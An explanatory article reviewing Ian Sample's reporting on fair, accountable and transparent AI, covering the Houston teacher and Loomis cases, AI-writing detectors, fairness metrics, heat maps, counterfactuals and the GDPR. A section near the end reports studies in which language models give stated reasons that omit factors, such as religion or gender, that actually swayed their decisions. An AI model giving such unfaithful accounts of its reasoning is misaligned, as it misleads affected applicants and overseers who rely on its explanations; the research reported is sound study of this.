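# Ian Sample's reporting on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI

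## What has Ian Sample reported about unfair decisions by AI?

Ian Sample is the science editor of the Guardian, a British newspaper, and co-hosts its Science Weekly podcast. He has a PhD in biomedical materials and worked at the Institute of Physics and at New Scientist magazine before joining the paper in 2003, according to his author page at the National Observer, a Canadian news site. He covers science in general, and since 2017 he has written several articles on computer systems that make decisions about people.

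An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as a loan refusal or a risk score. Many such systems learn from examples, called training data, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. A system is a black box if nobody can see how it gets from input to decision, either because its owner keeps this secret or because the process is too complex to follow. The usual example of the complex kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from data. Algorithmic bias means that a system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others or is less accurate for them. Transparency is how much outsiders can find out about whether a system is in use, what data it takes in and how it works. Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision and put right what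 went wrong.

Sample's first main article on the subject, "AI watchdog needed to regulate automated decision-making, say experts" (January 2017), reported a call for a regulator. "Give robots an 'ethical black box' to track and explain decisions, say scientists" (July 2017) covered a proposal to record what robots do and why. The central piece is "Computer says no: why making AIs fair, accountable and transparent is crucial" (5 November 2017). In July 2023 he reported on software that wrongly accuses people of using AI to write, and in 2025 and 2026 he wrote about chatbots and the race among AI companies.

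Sample writes mostly as a news reporter, so the opinions in these articles usually belong to the researchers he quotes. He gives his own opinion near the top of the November 2017 article. After describing two American court cases that ended in opposite ways, he argues that the popularity of AIs is not the problem, and that the question is whether they "are fair and can be held to account".

### The Houston teachers

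In the 2011–12 school year the Houston Independent School District in Texas began to rate teachers with EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System), a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The score, divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), determined which of five bands each teacher fell into, from "well above" at 2 or more to "well below" at less than −2. For several years pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014 it shed between a fifth and a quarter of those teachers.

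Sample reported that the teachers could not check their ratings because SAS treats the algorithm as a trade secret. He also reported that a federal judge found the program might violate the teachers' civil rights, and that the district then settled and agreed to stop using the software. Most of this is right, but the legal victory was narrower than his account suggests.

On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that the district could not win one of the four claims against it without a trial. That claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional right to a meaningful hearing before the state takes something from a person, in this case a job. A teacher facing dismissal must learn the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith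 concluded that Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The district did not audit the scores it received from SAS, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because that meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district and could change everyone else's rating.

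The teachers lost the other three claims. Smith rejected the argument that EVAAS scores bore no rational relation to good teaching, since the constitution allows governments "to use blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". He also dismissed the claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection. The ruling therefore establishes that teachers could not find out whether EVAAS was inaccurate or biased, without establishing that it was either.

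The settlement followed in October 2017, and Sample's summary of it is too broad. The district told the court that it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district promised in the settlement not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores for as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The president of the local union, Zeph Capo, argued that this effectively ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That is plausible, but the settlement still allowed the district to use such scores for other purposes, or for dismissals if a company disclosed its calculations. The case was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed around the country at about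 the same time, according to Education Week (2017).

### Eric Loomis and the Compas score

Sample's contrasting case is that of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man who was sentenced to prison after a program called Compas rated him a high risk for reoffending. Compas, made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

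Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, because Northpointe would not disclose how Compas weighs its factors. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

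In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of Loomis's arguments. On secrecy, the justices answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any of the answers or argued that the scores were wrong. They held that a judge may consider a score based on group data as one factor among several. They reasoned that because men and women reoffend at different rates, a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. They also relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without Compas.

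The court did restrict how judges may use the score. It may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. A judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), a news report from an American investigative newsroom, put its emphasis on the written warnings that must now accompany every score. There are five:

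- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how Compas weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether Compas disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Compas compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
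- Its purpose was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentences.

These warnings to judges are a fairly weak remedy because they give defendants nothing new to test. The claim that the score made no difference is also hard to reconcile with what the trial judge said at sentencing, although the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

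The Houston and Wisconsin rulings are easier to reconcile than Sample suggests when he presents them as opposite treatments of the same complaint. Smith described the Loomis decision in a footnote as a case about a score that had not determined the outcome, whereas Houston's policy made low scores grounds for ending a contract. Loomis could also check the facts that went into his score, but a Houston teacher could not, because each rating depended on the test results of other teachers' pupils across the state. Neither Loomis nor the teachers could see the calculation itself.

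### Bias without bad intent

Sample also writes that a system can treat people badly even if everyone who built it meant well. He gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains software to pick out promising job applicants, using information about employees who rose to the top. If the firm has a healthy culture, the software may well find good candidates. If people got ahead there by trampling on their colleagues, the software will look for applicants like them, even if nobody wrote code to favour ruthless people, because that preference is already in the training data.

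Sample also cites the real case of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington DC who lost her job in 2011 because of a low value-added score, despite good reviews of her classroom work. The Washington Post reported in 2012 that she suspected her pupils had arrived with inflated test results from their previous school. If she was right, a formula that measures progress from one year to the next would have counted the return to honest marks as her failure, even if the arithmetic was correct.

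### Programs that detect AI writing

Sample returned to the subject in July 2023 with "Programs to detect AI discriminate against non-native English speakers, shows study". After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, schools and universities began running students' work through software that estimates whether a machine wrote it. The error that matters most to an honest student is a false positive, in which the software labels human writing as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it labels this way.

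The article was based on a Stanford study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of the American essays and 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated (the preprint gives 61.2%). They unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

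The explanation lies in what many of these detectors measured. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each possible next word. One can therefore run any text through a model and ask how well it would have guessed each word from the words before it. For a text of *N* words, the average surprise is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

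and perplexity, the usual measure, is the exponential of *H*. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity, because the machine favours likely words. So does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary.

Liang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell to 11.8%, so the detectors were, perversely, more likely to accept the essays as human after a machine had rewritten them. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the false positive rate for those rose from 5% to 57%.

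Sample reports the main finding and the mechanism correctly but gets two details wrong. He wrote that one program flagged 98% of the TOEFL essays. In fact, 97.8% of the essays were flagged by at least one of the seven programs, which is much less damning for any single product. He also wrote that the detectors classified all of the reworded essays as human-written, but on average they still flagged about one in nine.

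The study is small, and Chinese candidates for a language test differ from American 13-year-olds in more than their command of English. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) object to this type of comparison because it mixes up language with topic, purpose and the individual writer. The rewording experiment partly addresses this objection because it holds the original essay fixed, and it is probably the stronger half of the evidence.

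How much of this is still true depends heavily on the detector. Park and colleagues tried 13 publicly available ones on academic manuscripts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had a hand in them. False positive rates ran from 0% to 100%. The four detectors that rely directly on how predictable the words are did worst, and flagged practically every manuscript. Yet Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models give to the same text, flagged almost none. So predictability may be usable as evidence after all, and the trouble seems to come from reading it raw. (There were no native writers in this test, so it measures how often detectors are wrong about non-native authors and not whether they treat them worse than others.)

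The leading commercial detectors now look much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three of them with an open-source detector on 1,992 passages, from news to résumés. The best, Pangram, had a false positive rate of essentially zero on medium-length and long passages, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged 30% to 78% of human text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. However, those passages came from well-known authors, not the people Sample was writing about.

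The most reassuring evidence for non-native writers comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero over the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have influenced them. The researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test. Applicants to a competitive graduate school presumably write better English than the average learner, which may help explain the result.

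In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) retested the original TOEFL and American essays with a commercial detector called Plagramme. It still wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the earlier 61.3%, but the gap remains too large to be fair. Predictable wording no longer explained the gap, since the detector's scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the text was on average. The same researchers found no systematic bias in Czech. Learners of Czech make more grammar and spelling errors, which makes their writing less predictable than native speakers'.

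The gap between native and non-native writers may also depend on text length. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant gap only for texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). A newer problem is that detectors flag writing that has been only lightly edited with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after such editing, Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These are not strictly false positives, because AI did edit the text. But students who think in one language and use AI to translate into another run a risk of being flagged that native speakers don't face.

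### What "fair" leaves open

Liang and colleagues measured unfairness as a gap in false positive rates between two groups. Other measures look just as reasonable, and Sample does not specify one when he asks whether AIs "are fair". The best-known dispute over these measures concerns Compas.

In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of Compas scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black people were about half as likely as white people to have a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that about the same share of black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend, so a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Both sides' calculations were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with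 disparate impact* (2017) that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that predicts reoffending equally well for both must produce different error rates.

Her proof rests on one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk. The letter *p* stands for the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and this is the quantity that Northpointe wanted to be equal. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. (Chouldechova writes it as one minus the false negative rate, which is the same thing.)

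The equation follows from simple counting. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, and PPV and TPR are 0.6 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged (60% of them reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
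| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

This tool is perfectly fair by Northpointe's measure but unfair by ProPublica's, because people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk label if they are in group A.

To lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, the tool can wrongly flag only 50 people in that group. If it still catches 300 reoffenders, its PPV in group A rises to 300 out of 350, or 86%, and "high risk" then means something different in each group. If the PPV has to stay at 60%, the tool can flag only 75 reoffenders in group A, so it misses 85% of the reoffenders there, compared with 40% in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

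The gap in the Florida data is smaller than in this example but large enough to matter. Chouldechova used the records of 3,696 black defendants, of whom 51% reoffended, and 2,454 white defendants, of whom 39% did. Some critics said ProPublica set the bar for "high risk" too low, at a score above four, but she found that a significant imbalance remained with a cutoff of seven. The base rates count only recorded reoffending. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and an equal PPV is not good evidence of equal treatment either.

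Chouldechova argues that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the choice of measure depends on what a high score leads to. She gives the example of a simple rule that assigns low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Under that rule, the average extra penalty for non-reoffenders in one group is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the minimum and maximum penalties. With the rates in the table and penalties of two and six years, non-reoffenders in group A serve an average of 1.2 years more than those in group B. If a high score instead brings extra help, such as a place on a treatment programme, a wrong flag does the person far less harm, and ProPublica's measure matters much less.

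## How can a decision from a black box be explained?

An explanation here means an account of why a system reached one particular decision. People often don't get one, and in his November 2017 article Sample blames secrecy and complexity, the two things that make a system a black box. The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis mainly faced secrecy, which a court or legislature can end by ordering a company to disclose its formula and data.

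Disclosure helps much less with complexity. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a very small neural network to predict law students' grades, and even that had 941 weights (connection strengths). A student who received a printout of all 941 would still not understand how the network predicted their grade. Explaining a complex system therefore requires a technical method that turns the calculation into something a person can use, and Sample describes two.

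### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

A group around Klaus-Robert Müller, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the method for image classifiers. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score for "horse". LRP divides that score among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its relevance. A pixel with positive relevance counted as evidence for a horse, and one with negative relevance counted as evidence against. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heat map.

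The division starts at the output and goes back one layer at a time. When the network classifies an image, unit *i* sends unit *k* in the next layer a signal, which is its own activation *a<sub>i</sub>* multiplied by the weight *w<sub>ik</sub>* of the connection. On the way back, LRP splits the relevance of unit *k* among the units that fed it, in proportion to those signals:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k \times \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

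The sum runs over all the units that feed *k*. A unit that feeds several others receives a share from each, and its relevance is the total. Since the shares of *R<sub>k</sub>* add up to *R<sub>k</sub>*, the relevances in each layer add up to the original score.

Suppose a network has two input pixels, two middle units called A and B, and an output score of 4. A contributed 3 of this and B contributed 1, so their relevances are 3 and 1. Two thirds of A's input came from the first pixel and one third from the second, so the first pixel gets 2 of A's relevance and the second gets 1. All of B's input came from the second pixel, so that pixel also gets B's 1. Each pixel ends up with 2, and the total is still 4.

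Real networks are more complicated because signals can be negative. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received signals of 3 and −2.9, the rule would assign them 120 and −116, which add up to 4 but would dominate the heat map. Researchers therefore use modified rules. One adds a constant to the denominator, which means it no longer conserves the total exactly, and another handles positive and negative signals separately. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single formula, so one decision can have several different LRP heat maps.

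### The horses and the copyright tag

Sample illustrates the method with two AIs that were both good at recognising horses. LRP showed that one relied on the animal and the other on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Bach, Montavon and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015). Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported it again, with further tests, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person.) The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images for comparing image classifiers.

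Only the system that relied on the horse was a neural network, though a reader of Sample's article would probably assume both were. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small patches of an image and scores them with a fairly simple formula. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%. Across all 20 categories the network led by 72% to 60%, so the near-tie on horses was a little suspicious in itself.

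About one fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, although Sample's account gives the impression that all of them did. The tag therefore cannot explain all of the classifier's success with horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer group the heat maps by similarity and found that the classifier also responded to a horse with its rider, and to hurdles and other riding scenery.

The main finding holds up, with evidence beyond the heat maps. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue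 because of the sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye.

### Do heat maps track the network?

A heat map that highlights a horse looks convincing because people already know where the horse is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and drew the maps again. Maps based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the score, changed substantially. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, even after all the learned weights had been replaced. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning.

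Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a similar fault in common versions of LRP. With a version that passes back only positive contributions, the map explaining a photograph's score for Persian cat was almost identical to the map explaining its score for King Charles spaniel. This happens because each step back multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes almost any starting point towards the same pattern. The last layers, where the network distinguishes cat from dog, then affect little more than the overall scale of the map. The basic proportional rule avoids this problem, but in many common networks it amounts to multiplying each pixel by its gradient, and the resulting maps are noisy.

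Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend LRP, which several of them helped to invent. They point out that a map of pure noise does extremely well in the randomisation test because it looks different every time. They also argue that some similarity between maps is right, because if the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, it should stay irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. When they blurred the regions that each map rated as important, they found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the regions that mattered to the network better than gradient maps did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that guided backpropagation passes a randomisation test when the tasks are redesigned so that each image contains several objects and only one determines the right answer.

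These replies show that a method can fail the original test and still be useful. They do less to answer the cat-and-dog result, since a map can highlight the regions that matter without showing why the network chose one label over another. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), using a photograph of a husky for which the "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" maps look essentially the same. Heat maps are probably best used as in the horse experiment, to find a suspicious region that someone then tests by editing the picture.

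### The smallest change that flips a decision

The other method Sample describes, counterfactual explanation, doesn't involve looking inside the network. It identifies the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. In his example, a lender refuses a mortgage to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and two co-authors proposed the idea, partly because they found no binding right to an explanation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The method doesn't require the applicant to understand the system or the company to publish its code.

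To find the change, a computer looks for altered data *x′* that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f(x′)* is the system's output for the altered data, and *y′* is the output the person wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and the second is the distance between the real and the altered data. λ sets how much the first term counts, and the computer keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the data change.

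The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. An imaginary lender, for example, approves a loan if income minus half of debt is at least £40,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 reaches only £25,000. The applicant would qualify with an income of £45,000 and the same debt, an income of £40,000 and no debt, or something in between, such as an income of £42,000 and a debt of £4,000. The table gives the distance to each by three measures. The weighted sum divides each change by how much that item typically varies among applicants, assumed to be £5,000 for income and £20,000 for debt.

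| Altered data | Plain sum of changes | Weighted sum | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £45,000, debt £10,000 | **£15,000** | 3.0 | £15,000 |
| Income £40,000, no debt | £20,000 | **2.5** | £14,142 |
| Income £42,000, debt £4,000 | £18,000 | 2.7 | **£13,416** |

Each measure gives a different answer (in bold), and all three are true. Wachter and colleagues suggest the weighted sum as a first choice because it tends to change few items, which makes the advice easy to follow. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the person can't change. That helps, but the lender still chooses which ones to show. The method also treats the items as independent, although someone may have to borrow for a course to earn more.

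A more serious objection is that a counterfactual doesn't show whether the rule behind a decision is reasonable. An applicant who is told that another £15,000 of income would have been enough doesn't learn whether that is a fair requirement. Unfairness can also stay hidden, as it did with the law-school network, whose training data led it to predict lower grades for black students. The researchers printed counterfactuals for five students. The two black students would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the test and been white. The three white students' explanations mentioned only the test score, so they gave no sign that race played any part in the network's predictions.

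Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but that one without such a change is not evidence that race had no effect. They expect large-scale statistics, the kind of evidence ProPublica used against Compas, to be better at finding systematic bias.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin would rather avoid black boxes, at least for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. She mainly criticizes a third kind of explanation, a simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so one used only to explain it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. Even a good imitation may rely on different factors. Race correlates with age and criminal record, so a model that uses race can reproduce Compas scores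 fairly well even if Compas ignores race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of confusing such a model's factors with those Compas uses in one part of its analysis, but her criticism doesn't apply to the gap in false positive rates.

This argument is weaker against the methods that Sample describes, because they don't imitate the system. LRP works with the network's own calculation, and anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by entering the altered data. Both kinds of explanation can still be badly incomplete.

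Rudin's case for interpretable models is stronger. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as Compas, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of those wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Three published rules would remove both the secrecy and the complexity, but a company can hardly charge for them, so Rudin doubts that the market will produce such models. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that people use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if they have proved that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

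The proposal seems right for risk scores and loans, where the data are a table of meaningful facts. Rudin's claim that simple models do as well is mostly about data of this kind. She accepts that neural networks brought major gains in recognising images, but she thinks researchers can make those networks more interpretable too without losing accuracy. Simple rules can also be unfair. The invented lender's rule is clear but may still be a bad one, and a rule based on past crimes inherits any bias in whom the police arrest. But a defendant can see a simple rule and argue with it.

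### Can language models explain themselves?

Researchers have since applied a version of LRP to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, according to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025). Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also write out reasons for its answer. Many models produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer, but the reasons stated there may not be the ones that led to the answer.

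Doubts about whether a model's written reasoning explains its decision go back several years. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a hint at a wrong answer influenced models' answers but was not mentioned in their reasoning. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), models wrote that gender should not influence immigration decisions and then slightly favoured women.

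Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for automated decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven language models pairs of applications for jobs, loans and university places. The applications in each pair differed in one respect, and the researchers looked for differences that changed the decision but didn't appear among the stated reasons. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, rejected one version, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two versions of an application got different decisions, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason.

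In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with black Americans by about three to five points, mostly without citing gender or race. These effects are small, and models often did cite the factors that swayed them, which the researchers then left off their list. Still, a rejected applicant who read the stated reasons would usually not have known that religion or gender played a role.

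In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by testing instead whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. Across 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other, stronger models, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

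However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers (also language models) made the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can cover the main factors well enough to be useful on average and still omit a factor that changes a few decisions in a hundred.

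Language models can also write counterfactuals about their own decisions, but the results are weaker. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models tend to suggest changes far larger than necessary, as if the invented lender told its applicant to earn £200,000. When they aim for a small change, it often doesn't alter the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming changes that alter their answers. It also found that one way of prompting made the explanations look more like human reasoning but made them less faithful to the model's actual decisions. It is unclear whether progress will solve the problem, since the 2025 paper found no clear benefit from size among the leading commercial models.

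*Position* (2026) proposes training models by rewarding them when their behaviour on altered inputs matches the reasons they gave. For now, the reliable way to find a hidden factor is to alter it in thousands of applications and count how many decisions change. An applicant can't run this test with a single refusal, although a company that uses the model can.

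## Who answers for a bad decision, and did the law change?

Someone who suspects that a system has treated them unfairly usually needs help from a person or body with more access to it. In 2017 Sample reported several researchers' proposals for providing that help. In 2019 he reported another, aimed at the people who build such systems.

### The remedies he reported

Sample's January 2017 article, "AI watchdog needed to regulate automated decision-making, say experts", covered a proposal by Wachter and two colleagues, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. They wanted a trusted third party, perhaps a regulator, with the power to inspect algorithms for people who believe that one has discriminated against them. Trade secrecy would not prevent this, because inspectors could examine a system without publishing its code. Sample returned to the idea in November, when Mittelstadt doubted that such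 a body could be equipped for the job. His doubt is reasonable, because a body that checks credit scores, police software and medical diagnosis needs people who understand those fields as well as machine learning, and companies can usually pay them more.

The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, went further in October 2017. It recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using black-box systems. It said outsiders should at least be able to audit and test whatever these agencies use, including software from private companies. The institute's main concern was due process, the issue on which the Houston teachers had won that May. Under such a rule, an agency would have to give up a system that can't be checked, even if nobody had proved that it caused harm. Agencies might lose some accurate systems,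 but if Rudin is right about simple models, the loss would be small for risk scores.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, suggested a licensing system like the one for architects. Architects have to qualify and register, and inspectors check buildings for safety, so a named professional can be held responsible if a building collapses. The comparison is weaker for systems that keep changing, because a building stays much the same after inspection but a company can retrain a model every week.

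Sample's July 2017 article, "Give robots an 'ethical black box' to track and explain decisions, say scientists", was about machines that can physically hurt people. It was based on *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) by Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford. They proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This kind of black box is meant to make a machine easier to understand. It would continuously store what the robot's sensors detect and relevant data about its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

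Winfield and Jirotka's idea has led to a working device. Keri Grieman of Oxford reported in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents* (2022) that the RoboTIPS project had built a recorder and was testing it on various robots, in laboratories and in simulated accidents. If a care robot fails to respond to a call for help from someone who has fallen, the record might show whether a loud fan drowned out the call or the robot picked it up and misinterpreted it. Grieman acknowledges that someone still has to interpret the data, which may be hard if a neural network made the decision.

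In August 2019 Sample reported that Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London, wanted mathematicians and engineers to take an ethical oath, as doctors do ("Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic"). They would pledge to think about the harm their work might cause. Fry complained that medical students learn about ethics from the first day, while in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best".

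In a reply on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, other researchers agreed that ethics matters but thought statistical training was more urgent. They pointed out that doctors must ultimately obey the law, not an ancient oath. They also argued that the designers of biased sentencing software might have questioned its predictions if they had known more about unrepresentative data. That is probably true of some systems, but better training wouldn't have settled the Compas dispute, which was about how to define fairness. Like an oath, training also doesn't give the person affected by a decision anyone to complain to.

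### What the GDPR promised

Sample's most specific legal claim, in the November 2017 article, is that the GDPR was "far weaker than the rights suggest". The law was due to take effect the following May, and its main provisions on automated decisions are these:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.
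- Articles 13 and 14 oblige organisations to tell people about such decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information themselves.
- Recital 71, part of the law's introduction, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights on their own.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that the GDPR gives people much less than most assumed. Article 22's list of safeguards leaves out explanation, which appears only in the recital. They read Articles 13 to 15 as covering how a system works in general, partly because an organisation must provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, people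 have only a limited "right to be informed". In January 2017, Sample gave the example of someone refused a credit card, who might learn that the algorithm had used their credit history, age and postcode, but not why their application was rejected.

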